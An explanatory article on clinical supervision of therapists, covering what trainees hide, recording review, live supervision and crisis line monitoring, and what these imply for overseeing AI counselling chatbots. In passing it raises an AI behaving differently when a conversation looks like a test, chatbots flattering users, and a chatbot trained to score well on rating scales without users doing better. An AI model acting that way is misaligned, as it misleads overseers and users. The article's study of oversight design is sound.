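# What clinical supervision practice teaches about human oversight of AI counselling

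## What are clinical supervision and AI counselling?

Clinical supervision is the formal oversight of a practitioner's client work by a senior clinician, to keep clients safe and help the practitioner develop. Counsellors, psychotherapists and clinical psychologists train under supervision, and in some health services they continue it throughout their careers. AI counselling is any conversation in which an AI system gives emotional support, coaching or therapy, whether or not the system was built for that. Tens of millions of people now have such conversations, often with no clinician involved. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that AI systems in this role need an equivalent of clinical supervision, with regular outside oversight and a way to escalate serious cases.

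### What supervision is for

*IAPT Supervision Guidance* (Turpin and Wheeler, 2011) was written for the English public programme that treats anxiety and depression, now called NHS Talking Therapies. It defines supervision as a formal relationship in which the therapist agrees, by contract, to present client work openly and honestly enough for the supervisor to see how the therapist works. The American Psychological Association (APA), which accredits doctoral programmes in psychology, defines the relationship as "evaluative and hierarchical" and as extending over time. The supervisor uses it to improve the trainee's work, monitor the quality of the service and act as a gatekeeper. Together, the two definitions describe an awkward arrangement in which the trainee must be candid with someone who has a say in whether they pass.

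Most accounts describe three functions of supervision, though the wording varies. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018) lists them as better outcomes for patients, support for therapists, and better performance and professional development.

Under the manual, supervisors protect clients by routinely reviewing risk for every patient, including those whom neither the supervisor nor the therapist would have chosen to discuss. Turpin and Wheeler explain that a therapist can miss something in a case that looks straightforward. If a therapist is unfit to practise, the supervisor must also ensure that the work improves or that the therapist stops until it does.

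Supervisors develop therapists' skills by giving feedback on actual sessions. This feedback is partly meant to keep treatment close to the protocols that worked in clinical trials, since therapists drift from them. Turpin and Wheeler warn supervisors to watch for "CBT-lite", a diluted form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the structured treatment that makes up most of the programme's work. Supervisors also provide support. Therapists spend their days with other people's distress, sometimes at high volume, and the supervisor's job includes noticing when one of them is not coping. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (2025) pooled the controlled trials and found only weak evidence that supervision improves clients' symptoms, yet it is a mandatory part of psychotherapy training in various countries.

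### A trainee's week

A trainee in NHS Talking Therapies who is learning to deliver full courses of CBT spends two days a week at a university and the rest of the week in the service, where she treats patients. She has fewer patients than her qualified colleagues, and the first ones have problems that are not too complex. She is alone with the patient for most of these sessions.

Patients fill in standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale. The trainee's weekly hour of individual supervision starts with these scores and how they have changed. If one patient's depression score has halved since the first session while another's has not changed for five weeks, the supervisor can ask about the second patient before the trainee has chosen what to discuss.

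Then the trainee describes what the patient said, what she tried, where she got stuck and what she plans for next time. One hour is too short to discuss every patient, so they take urgent cases first and cover the rest over several weeks (the 2011 guidance allowed two to four). NHS England cautions against spending the time only on difficult cases or only on those going well. The supervisor relies on the trainee's account, which is shaped by her memory, her judgement and her wish to look competent.

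A recording avoids that filter. With the patient's permission, the trainee records a session, and the supervisor listens to it and scores it on a scale such as the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which measures how skilfully the therapist works (competence). Similar scales measure how closely the therapist follows the intended treatment (adherence). On one of her university days, the trainee also takes selected cases to a second supervisor, in a group of two or three trainees, for about an hour and a half.

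Occasionally a supervisor watches a session as it happens. The simplest way is to sit in, or to run the session jointly with the trainee and talk it over afterwards. Some clinics use a one-way mirror or a video link instead. In bug-in-the-eye supervision, the supervisor types short messages during the session that appear on a screen only the therapist can see. In an audio version, the therapist hears the supervisor's comments.

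Supervision can also happen in groups, where each participant needs at least 20 to 30 minutes if the group is to review some of everyone's cases. In peer supervision, colleagues of equal rank supervise each other. Supervisors also discuss their own supervising with a colleague, which the NHS manual calls meta-supervision. Line management, which deals with running the service, is separate from supervision and is done by a different person.

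Case management supervision works differently from all of these. It is for psychological wellbeing practitioners, who deliver brief treatments such as guided self-help to large numbers of patients. Practitioner and supervisor review many cases in one session, using software that tracks the caseload, and they always discuss patients who have reached a set stage of treatment or who show particular clinical features. Turpin and Wheeler justify the method on the grounds that a service with high caseloads can lose track of a patient.

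### What training bodies require

CACREP, which accredits US counselling degrees, sets out its fieldwork standards in *Section 4*. Students must complete a practicum of at least 100 hours, 40 of them with actual clients, and then an internship of 600 hours, 240 of them with clients. Throughout both, they receive on average one hour a week of supervision alone or with one other student, and an hour and a half in a group of no more than twelve. A student who finished the practicum in eight weeks, the shortest term permitted, would see clients for five hours a week and be supervised for two and a half. The standards also require recordings or live supervision of students' work with clients. When faculty provide the individual supervision, a course may have at most six students per faculty member.

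APA requires only one direct observation of a psychology doctoral trainee per evaluation period. The supervisor can observe in the room, through a one-way mirror, over live video, or from an audio or video recording, and a training site that bans all of these gets no exemption. The observer must be the person who evaluates the trainee and is legally responsible for the service. APA says it requires observation because it yields information "that cannot be obtained through other methods". A programme can still comply if a supervisor observes one session in a semester and learns about the rest from conversation, notes and scores.

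Supervision varies after therapists qualify, so Williams and colleagues overstate it when they call it "universally applied". Robert Levenson, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, notes that other people rarely review a therapist's work once formal training ends. But NHS Talking Therapies expects qualified staff to have the weekly hour too, with some live or recorded observation.

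### Four kinds of AI counselling

For oversight, it is more useful to distinguish supportive chatbots by who is responsible for the conversation than by how they feel to use or which language model they run on. Different chatbots can feel much the same to users, and the same model can power very different products.

Technology companies build general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to help with almost anything, and no clinician has taken on their users as patients. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences likens using them for therapy to taking an over-the-counter remedy, except that these chatbots have reached the public without formal approval or rigorous testing as treatments.

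A companion app, such as Character.AI, is also run by a company, but it offers an ongoing relationship with a character. The Academy's authors suggest that such a product might need much less human oversight if it is a friend and doesn't claim to treat anybody. They add that safety concerns remain, particularly when children or people with severe mental illness use it.

Developers of purpose-built therapy bots intend them to deliver psychological help, and may test them in trials. In one trial, people monitored Therabot, a generative AI system from a team that includes the researcher Nicholas Jacobson. Jacobson, another contributor to the Academy's publication, believes that no generative AI is ready to work fully on its own in mental health care. Williams and colleagues observe that therapy-focused tools still often run with no person reviewing what they produce.

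The last of the four kinds is a coaching tool used as part of treatment with a human clinician. The patient uses it between appointments, and a professional already responsible for their care can follow what happens. Only this kind has a supervisor-like figure in place from the start. In *Navigate the Talking Therapies Manual*, Limbic advertises something close to this to NHS services, with on-demand conversational support and integration with each patient's treatment plan.

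The kinds of chatbot used for counselling overlap. A user can ask a general-purpose chatbot to act as a therapist, and may talk to a companion character mostly about their depression. Some US states have nonetheless begun to legislate for particular kinds.

### How many people use it

The newest figures come mainly from the United States and vary a good deal depending on the question and who answered it. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, and Pew Research Center (2026) polled adults in late winter. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers people aged 12 to 21. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a journal study of adults who already use generative AI.

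| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| KFF | The same adults | Used AI to talk through personal mental health concerns | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| RAND | 1,009 people in the US aged 12–21, November 2025 | Used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
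| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Used it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third |

The last row is much higher than the others mostly because it excludes people who do not use generative AI. KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up symptoms. The 9% who talked through their own concerns come closest to counselling, and that figure is close to Pew's 10%. One in ten American adults is about 26 million people.

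AI use for emotional support varies more by age than by survey. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 use AI this way, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Use for companionship is lower at every age, at 7% and 1% for the same two groups. Among the young people RAND surveyed, AI use rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. The later figure represents about 8.2 million people and almost equals the 19.8% who had received counselling from a mental health professional.

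Among RAND's young users, 63% had told nobody that they went to chatbots for advice. About 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, although the researchers suspect that this may partly reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. Among the adults in KFF's poll who had used AI for their mental health, about four in ten later followed up with a professional. According to Gawel, almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help.

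There is less evidence from Britain. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. The 49% is the rise they had seen over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support, which is a much weaker measure of scale than the population surveys. The poll is more informative about respondents' concerns. Seven in ten were concerned about clients using AI for mental health support, but even more, 88%, were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight.

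### Supervising an AI counsellor

Discussions of that oversight often use the terms human-in-the-loop, where a person reviews every output of an AI system, and human-on-the-loop, where people monitor the system's overall performance and review selected cases.

Writers on mental health often use "human in the loop" more loosely. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences uses it for a licensed clinician who prescribes an AI therapy, monitors whether it works and manages adverse events. That clinician need not read every message. By the strict definitions, a trainee's supervisor is mostly "on the loop", because they check everybody's scores, hear about the cases in turn and sample a few sessions.

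Someone has to supervise an AI counsellor, and a general-purpose chatbot has no clinic to appoint that person. The supervisor also needs material to review. A chatbot can leave a complete transcript of every conversation, which no human therapist does, but its users have seldom filled in the symptom questionnaires that start a trainee's weekly supervision hour. Supervision also requires deciding which conversations to read, and whether to read messages before or after users see them. The supervisor's findings then have to reach someone with the authority to change the system or take it out of service.

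## What do supervisors learn from recordings that trainees do not tell them?

A supervisor who never sees or hears a session knows only what the trainee reports. This is usual once American counsellors leave university and start working towards a licence. Cook, Welfare and Jones (2020) cite a survey in which these counsellors relied on self-report 80% of the time in supervision, and used recordings, live supervision and direct observation about 10% of the time each. Several research teams have asked trainees what they leave out of their reports.

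### What trainees leave out

In the best-known survey, Ladany, Hill, Corbett and Nutt (1996) asked trainees what they had withheld from their supervisor (nondisclosure) and why. Mehr, Ladany and Caskie (2010) asked only about the most recent supervision session, in which trainees had withheld 2.68 things on average. Yourman and Farber (1996) looked at how often trainees told supervisors what they wanted to hear. Cook, Welfare and Romero (2018) asked counselling students on internships to describe a time they had withheld something they thought significant. Cook and colleagues (2020) gave counsellors a list of 30 topics and asked how fully they had disclosed each one.

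| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladany and colleagues, 1996 | 108 trainees, mostly doctoral students | Withheld anything from the supervisor | 97.2% |
| Mehr and colleagues, 2010 | 204 trainees | Withheld anything in the latest supervision session | 84.3% |
| Yourman and Farber, 1996 | Therapists under supervision | Told the supervisor what he or she wanted to hear, at moderate to high frequency | 47% |
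| Cook and colleagues, 2018 | 110 counselling students | Described withholding something significant | 60% |
| Cook and colleagues, 2020 | 107 counsellors not yet licensed | Withheld at least part of something on the list | 95.3% |
| The same survey | The same counsellors | Withheld at least one thing completely | 53.3% |

The highest figures count any omission, however small. In the 2020 survey, counsellors rated each topic from 1 (fully disclosed) to 7 (decided not to disclose), and a single rating of 2 was enough to put a counsellor in the 95.3%. Only 10.5% of the counsellors who received the survey sent back a usable reply, so those who answered may not be typical.

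Much of what trainees hide concerns the supervisor. The 13 topics that counsellors in the 2020 survey most often withheld completely were all about supervision. More than a fifth had said nothing about a negative reaction to their supervisor's behaviour or attitudes, and 16.8% had said nothing about doubts over the supervisor's competence. Only one counsellor had completely concealed a clinical mistake, and two-thirds said they had disclosed their mistakes in full. Žvelc and Žvelc report in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision* that as many as 90% of trainees in the 1996 survey gave at least one example of hiding negative thoughts or feelings about the supervisor.

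Counsellors often told their supervisors only part of what had happened with a client. In the 2020 survey, 29 of the 44 who had behaved unprofessionally with a client held back at least some of it, as did 49 of the 66 who had had an unfavourable interaction with a client. Hiding a disagreement with a supervisor can also affect treatment. *Understanding Supervisee Nondisclosures in Supervision with Videorecording Review* (Foskett, 2018) cites a 1983 study in which a third of the trainees who hid such conflicts were selective about the case details they reported. A quarter of trainees pretended to comply with the supervisor and then did something else.

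In the 2018 survey, 66 students described an example of something they had kept from their supervisor. The most common reason, given by 12 of them, was wanting to make a good impression. Eight thought the matter was unimportant, eight had feelings such as embarrassment or shame about it, and eight considered the supervisor unfit or unavailable. Students understandably want to impress the person who evaluates them. But a trainee who thinks something is unimportant will leave it out even with a supervisor she trusts.

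However, Farber and Coren (2015) conclude that beginning therapists are generally honest about their clinical experiences. In *Discrepancies Between Beginning Psychotherapists' Clinical Self-Perceptions and Their Presentation to Supervisors*, they asked 133 trainees to compare 32 feelings and behaviours in their sessions with what they told supervisors. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference, the largest gap was for anxiety, at 4.68. Even awareness of their own erotic feelings averaged 4.10. Farber and Coren accept that people who conceal things from supervisors may also conceal them in a survey. Their averages are compatible with the higher figures in the table, since a trainee can be honest in general and still leave out something important.

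### What therapists do not notice

Suppose a patient remarks that his family would be better off without him, and the trainee, busy with a homework sheet, moves on. She may not mention the remark in supervision because she never noticed it, but a supervisor who listens to the recording can hear it.

Therapists also misjudge how well they are doing. In *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance* (2022), Austrian therapists from every school of therapy rated their own work above that of the average colleague. They also overestimated how often patients did well and missed some who were getting worse. This may be a bigger problem for supervisors than concealment, because therapists have no reason to bring up a case they believe is going well.

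Researchers can check self-ratings by having observers rate recordings of the same sessions. In *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*, Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026) did this for 165 sessions by 18 therapists at a New York clinic. Right after each session, the therapists rated how extensively they had used seven family therapy techniques. Their ratings matched the observers' fairly well, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and a value near 0 means almost none. The ICC between two observers rating the same session was 0.88.

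The therapists were less accurate in reporting their use of techniques that take more interpretation. The ICC fell to 0.31 for exploring the themes behind a family's conflicts, such as trust or loyalty. Therapists tended to overestimate their use of family techniques when they saw one person alone. The conditions favoured accurate reporting, since the therapists had volunteered, had trained three hours on the rating form and knew they were handing in the recordings. Marino and colleagues note that earlier studies in community clinics found only modest to weak agreement, with therapists tending to overestimate their use of techniques. Most of this research also concerns how much therapists use a technique, which is easier to report than how skilfully they use it.

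Patients' ratings do not solve the problem. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024), patients and therapists rated how closely a whole course of treatment had followed CBT, and their ratings were unrelated (ICC −0.14). Patients rated adherence as high, while observers who listened to a single session rated it as moderate.

### How recording review works

A therapist who chooses which recorded session to submit can pick her best work, so assessors who want a fair picture often choose at random. ACF's *Cognitive Processing Therapy*, a US government page on a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), describes a certification that requires at least minimal competency in two or more randomly selected sessions. In the trial behind *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* (2024), an independent member of the trials unit drew 251 of 2,269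 sessions, about one in nine. Every therapist had at least one session rated, but some had as many as 60. To assess each therapist, an assessor would have to draw sessions separately for each one.

A rater then scores the session. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale has 11 items worth up to 6 points each, for a maximum of 66. Six items cover general therapeutic skills and five cover CBT strategy and technique, according to *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial with Australian social workers. The revised scale has 12 items and named levels, which *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* (2025) lists from "incompetent" to "expert", with a score of 3 as minimally acceptable.

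CBT trials conventionally require therapists to score at least 40 points on the original scale. A therapist who scored 4 on ten items and 0 on the eleventh would pass, whichever item the 0 was for. The epilepsy trial, which used the revised scale, set a lower overall threshold of half the available points, but also required at least 2 on every item. For a supervisor concerned with safety, the minimum on every item is more useful than the total.

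Expert raters do not always give the same score. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* describes a CBT training programme whose raters practised on a standard set of recordings and met every month to discuss a session they had all rated. On 15 shared sessions their exact scores differed (ICC = 0.61), but they agreed 93% of the time on whether a therapist had reached 40, the score that counted as good enough.

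Agreement between observers takes work to achieve and maintain. The observers in the New York study met twice a week for two months, and could begin scoring only after reaching an ICC of 0.65 on 80% of the items. They then met weekly to catch drift, the gradual change in how a rater applies a scale. Two randomly paired observers scored each session.

Rating sessions is slow. Kühne, Heinze and Weck (2020), in *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, allowed about 30 minutes to rate a 20-minute role-play. At that pace, rating an hour of therapy would take an hour and a half.

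Finally, the supervisor or rater gives the therapist feedback, often while they watch parts of the recording together. The recording shows what the trainee did with a client but not why, so the supervisor still has to ask, and the trainee can still hold things back. Foskett studied three counselling students whose supervisors reviewed video with them. She played each student a recording of the supervision session and asked what they had been thinking but had not said. The students had withheld thoughts even while reviewing the video, partly because they were anxious about their performance and partly to avoid confrontation. Foskett adds that a supervisor and student may not finish the video, because time is limited and they stop to talk.

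### Does feedback from recordings help patients?

Weck, Junga and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome*, tested this with 67 trainees and 114 patients with major depression. Each patient had 20 sessions of CBT. In the half randomly assigned to feedback, independent raters scored videotaped sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale and gave the therapist feedback five times during treatment. The therapists who received feedback improved more on the scale than the control group. Their patients' depression fell, but no more than in the control group, and the groups did not differ in therapeutic alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks).

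The therapists received feedback on the same scale that the researchers used to measure their progress, so some of the gain may have come from learning what raters look for. Higher competence was related to lower depression towards the end of therapy, which is one sign that the scale captures something useful. A trial by Martino and colleagues, which Kühne and colleagues cite, also found that supervision using recordings improved therapists' competence more than supervision using verbal reports.

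*A randomized controlled effectiveness trial of training strategies in cognitive processing therapy* (Monson, Shields and colleagues, 2018) more directly compared case discussion with and without recordings. Its 134 therapists had just attended a workshop on cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for PTSD. One group then received no consultation. A second group discussed their cases with an expert for an hour a week over six months, and a third did the same but also played parts of their recorded sessions.

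The therapists treated 188 patients, who improved in all three groups. PTSD scores fell by 19.64 points where therapists discussed cases without recordings and by 10.54 where they received no consultation, a statistically significant difference. Monson and colleagues concluded that training should include consultation but that audio review may be unnecessary, at least for structured treatments. Swanson, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Glimpse into the “Black Box”* that the two consultation groups did not differ significantly. The trial therefore gives no sign that adding recordings helped, but it does not show that they did harm.

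The researchers suggest that the treatment's manual may explain the result. It sets out what to do in each session, so therapists may have needed less correction of their technique and more help applying it to a particular patient. Playing audio also took up discussion time, and the technology sometimes failed. Swanson and colleagues examined the consultation sessions of 60 of the therapists and found that discussing how to apply specific strategies to individual cases was the only activity linked to greater improvement in patients.

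The trial also tested a light form of review, in which therapists usually played five to ten minutes of a session every other week, or one to two hours over six months. They normally chose the segment themselves, and consultants asked for random ones only in later sessions, if the therapist had not identified a difficulty. This procedure is better suited to teaching than to finding mistakes that a therapist has missed or would prefer to hide.

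Neither trial tested whether recordings help supervisors catch dangerous practice. With fewer than 200 patients each, the trials could measure average changes in symptoms, but they might not have included a single case of badly handled suicide risk. The case for recordings as a safety check rests mainly on evidence that therapists leave things out when they talk to supervisors and misjudge their own work.

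### Scoring every session by machine

Since a careful rating can take longer than the session, human supervisors hear only a small fraction of therapists' work. Several teams have tried to use AI to score all of it. The results look best in artificial conditions. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) reported high agreement between an AI scorer and the consensus of human raters, with intraclass correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. But they tested the scorer mainly on conversations between an AI playing a student therapist and an AI playing the patient. They instructed the AI students to act as novices, intermediates or experts, which made the differences unusually easy to detect. Only 3 of the 16 human raters for each type of therapy were doctors, and the researchers recruited the rest online.

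In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score transcripts of about 2,000 hours of real therapy for qualities such as empathy, rapport and how much clients disclosed. On a sample that people also rated, the intraclass correlations (ICCs) between the model's and people's ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The human raters were university students, so these figures do not show that the model agrees with experienced supervisors.

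In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) compared AI with supervisors. Two experts rated 30 real sessions of CBT for people with psychosis, answering 60 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the therapist had set an agenda or reviewed homework. The researchers' preferred method gave a small language model six questions at a time and made it find relevant passages in the transcript before answering.

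On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.46 against the experts, while the experts scored 0.71 against each other on the ten sessions they both rated. The model's balanced accuracy was 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Its mistakes largely cancelled out, so its estimate of how often therapists met the criteria was almost exactly right on average. A clinic could use such a model to follow trends across hundreds of sessions, but it would be unfair to judge a therapist by the model's rating of a single session. Pillai and colleagues say that nobody should use the system to make decisions about a clinician's competence or employment without human review.

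The model also wrote feedback for therapists. Three mental health experts rated the feedback on clarity, usefulness and how easy it was to act on, with average scores between 4.2 and 4.62 out of 5. But when they compared two versions of the feedback, they agreed only slightly on which was easier to act on (kappa 0.15) and no better than chance on which was clearer. Developers will struggle to use the experts' preferences to improve the feedback if the experts cannot agree on which version is better.

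In Kenya, young lay providers run group sessions in secondary schools. Each supervisor oversees about ten providers and has no time to listen to whole recordings. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that scores the recordings and writes reports for supervisors. In 52 sessions, its scores agreed little with human scores (intraclass correlations between −0.06 and 0.20). They were also lower, averaging 5.14 on a seven-point scale against the supervisors' 5.93.

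Those ICCs may make the system look worse than it was, because most human scores were close to the top of the scale and ICCs tend to be low when scores vary little. On another measure of agreement, the system did well in three of the six areas, including skill, while the human raters agreed only moderately among themselves. But the system scored providers far too low on covering the required content, which Lilan and colleagues attribute to how it interpreted the rating instructions. The recordings were also difficult, because providers and students mixed English, Kiswahili and Sheng in noisy classrooms, and the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 34%.

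These studies used small or older language models, and stronger ones may agree better with experts. A safety check also needs more than agreement on general skills. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, a review from November 2026, discusses a system that detects whether a crisis counsellor carried out a suicide risk assessment. The review points out that detecting an assessment does not establish whether it was any good or whether the counsellor then did the right thing.

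### Reviewing an AI counsellor's transcripts

A reviewer with a complete transcript does not have to rely on anyone's memory or honesty to know what an AI counsellor said. Transcripts of text chats also have no transcription errors. The record is as good as a recording of a therapist, provided that the system does not behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. It still omits any important facts the user left out and what happened in the user's life after the conversation.

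Someone must still choose which conversations the reviewers read. A company that selects them for outside reviewers is in much the same position as a trainee who picks her best recording. Having an independent person draw conversations at random, as in the epilepsy trial, would work here too, but a sample small enough for people to read may contain no rare emergencies.

Reviewers would also need a suitable scale. CBT scales give credit for setting an agenda and assigning homework, which may not be relevant for someone who messages a chatbot at two in the morning after a break-up. The scale that Pillai and colleagues used partly allows for this, because it also gives therapists credit for rightly leaving something out. A scale for AI counselling should require a minimum score on every safety item, so that a warm and fluent conversation cannot pass if the AI ignored a suicide risk. The clinicians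 who use it would need to train together and regularly rate the same conversations, as the New York observers did.

A screening model, a second AI system that scores or flags conversations, could then check those that nobody reads. It might be less accurate than the systems above, which mostly scored human therapists, so developers would have to compare its output with clinicians' ratings of real AI conversations. They should also be careful about training the chatbot to score well. In the trial by Weck and colleagues, therapists' scores rose but their patients did no better, and a company would have to measure how users were doing to know whether the same had happened with its chatbot.

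## What does watching a session live add?

A supervisor who reviews a recording hears a mistake only after the client has gone home, and by then the trainee may have repeated it. Leiden University (2017), describing a project to supervise students through tablets, notes that repeating mistakes is a particular risk when trainees have more than one session a day. Specific feedback is also harder to give afterwards. A supervisor who watches live can correct the trainee while the client is still there, if there is a way to do so without derailing the session.

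### Ways to reach the therapist

Family therapists began using one-way mirrors in the 1950s. At first, the supervisor or team behind the mirror watched the session and commented only afterwards, as Böhm, Lindorfer and Sternek (2026) explain in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*. Supervisors gradually found ways to intervene during the session. These methods differ in speed and in how much they disrupt the session.

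| Format | When guidance can arrive | What disturbs the session |
|---|---|---|
| One-way mirror or video link alone | After the session | Only the knowledge that someone is watching |
| Knock on the door | Once the supervisor has walked in | Everybody stops talking |
| Telephone call into the room | Once the therapist picks up | The phone rings and the client waits |
| Earpiece | At once | The therapist has to listen to two people |
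| Text on a screen (bug-in-the-eye) | Once the supervisor has typed and the therapist has looked | The therapist glances away |
| Supervisor in the room | At once | A third person is there throughout |

According to *Tablet assisted live supervision*, supervisors adopted the earpiece partly to avoid the ringing telephone, which clients had reported was disruptive during sessions. Text on a screen seems to have advantages over sound, since the therapist can finish her sentence before reading it. But she can also overlook the text, so a supervisor who sees an emergency may still need to walk into the room.

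Böhm and colleagues train psychotherapists in Austria, where students first practise on each other, using their own real problems, while about eight fellow students and two instructors watch. An instructor can step in when a conversation gets stuck or to prevent a serious mistake. This gives beginners confidence but can also make them very insecure in tense moments, so Böhm and colleagues advise agreeing beforehand on when help is needed and discussing afterwards how the intervention felt. They base this on their own experience and interviews with graduates, and did not measure either effect.

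### Live and delayed supervision in trials

In *The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence*, Weck, Jakob and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 23 trainees to live "bug-in-the-eye" supervision or to supervision with video after the session. The trainees treated 42 patients, 19 of them under live supervision, over 25 sessions of CBT. Two independent raters, who did not know which supervision each therapist had received, scored therapeutic alliance and competence on 195 videotapes.

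Both scores were significantly higher under live supervision. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for first-session scores, so the therapists in the live group may already have been better. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in a large trial, but this one had only 11 therapists in one group and 12 in the other, so a few strong ones could have skewed the result. Patients' outcomes did not differ between the groups.

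The trial is more reassuring about whether live supervision bothers patients. A second analysis, *Patients' and therapists' experiences of general change mechanisms* (2018), used questionnaires that patients and therapists filled in after every session. Patients' ratings of the alliance and of their experiences in therapy changed similarly in both groups, although half the therapists sometimes read messages while they talked. Therapists under live supervision reported a larger increase in "problem actuation", which means bringing the patient's problems and the associated emotions into the session, but their patients reported no such difference.

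Even in the live group, supervisors watched only a minority of sessions. The trial's registration, listed in Veeva's *Acceptance and efficacy of live supervision*, provided for eight live supervisions and four delayed ones while each therapist treated two patients for 26 sessions apiece. The researchers also excluded patients with suicidal tendencies, so the trial cannot show whether live supervision prevents serious harm.

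Most writers on live supervision are more enthusiastic than the evidence warrants. *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training* (Maaß, Kühne and colleagues, 2022) found 138 publications, of which 87% took a positive view and 55% contained no empirical research. Only eight were randomised trials, with 339 participants in total. These trials compared trainees' skills, patients' outcomes and other measures. Live supervision did better than no supervision in 78% of the comparisons, but better than delayed supervision in only 13%. Maaß and colleagues conclude that live supervision is probably as effective as delayed supervision, though they want more and better trials.

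A later experiment produced a much larger effect. Maaß, Kühne, Ay-Bryson and colleagues (2023) asked 69 psychology students to conduct the beginning of a CBT session with a standardised patient, a person trained to play a patient. All of them then repeated the task, but only one group had live supervision from a licensed psychotherapist. Observers rated that group's skills much higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of at least 0.91. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.91 means that the average student with live supervision did better than about 82% of the students without it.

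However, the observers scored students while a supervisor was still helping them. The experiment is good evidence that a beginner performs better with an expert prompting her, which is what matters to the client she is seeing, but not that she will do better alone the following week. It also compared live supervision with practice without supervision, not with delayed supervision. The supervised students were satisfied with the feedback, but they gained no more than the others in self-efficacy (belief in their own ability) or in how they rated their own skills. The University of Potsdam, where several of the researchers work, lists a second experiment that compares live with standard supervision, and a study of how well trainees carry a supervisor's guidance into their next session.

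Live supervision can also work at a distance. Smith, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Training Substance Abuse Clinicians in Motivational Interviewing Using Live Supervision Via Teleconferencing*, studied 97 drug treatment counsellors who had attended a two-day workshop on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Of these, 32 then had live supervision by teleconference, 32 had supervision based on tapes and the rest had only the workshop. The share of counsellors who reached the strictest standard of proficiency differed significantly between the three groups, but that alone does not show that live supervision worked better than tapes. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer supervision combining the two might bring more counsellors up to a high standard. They add that supervisors would have to reduce the cost and time involved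 before many services could use it.

### What monitors hear on crisis lines

None of this research deals with emergencies, which are routine on crisis lines. Crisis lines are also the human service most like chat counselling, since a counsellor talks by phone or text with a stranger who may never make contact again. In silent monitoring, a second person listens to a live call without joining in.

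In *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention*, Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle (2007) reported on 2,611 monitored calls to 14 centres in the US 1-800-SUICIDE network. They thought counsellors might have saved some lives, but the counsellors did not systematically assess suicide risk, and a few of their responses were unacceptable.

*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) gives the details for 1,431 callers. Counsellors did not ask 723 of them, about half, whether they were thinking of suicide. In another 474 calls, either the counsellor asked or the caller brought it up, but in 46% of those the counsellor did not ask about the means. Counsellors knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had decided how, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was already in progress.

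Many of the same calls went well in other respects. By the end, 40% of callers were more hopeful and almost half were less helpless. A supervisor who judged the calls by how callers seemed to feel could easily have overlooked the questions that weren't asked.

Joiner and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers contacted 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as not suicidal. Fifty-two said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of them said they had told the counsellor, which a monitor could have heard. The other 25 had apparently never mentioned it, so a monitor could have noticed only that the counsellor hadn't asked about suicidal thoughts.

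The findings led the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a newer federally funded network, to set standards for assessing suicide risk. It expected all its centres to follow them by September 2007. Counsellors were to ask every caller about current suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts in the past two months and any previous suicide attempt.

Gould, Cross, Pisani and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, then examined whether a two-day course improved the calls. They staggered the course across 17 Lifeline centres and used 1,507 monitored calls from suicidal people in 2008 and 2009. Callers who spoke to a trained counsellor were more likely to end the call less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. But the trained counsellors did not assess suicide risk more comprehensively than the untrained ones, so the course did not close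 the gap that monitoring had identified. A supervisor able to message the counsellor during the call could have prompted them to ask the missing question.

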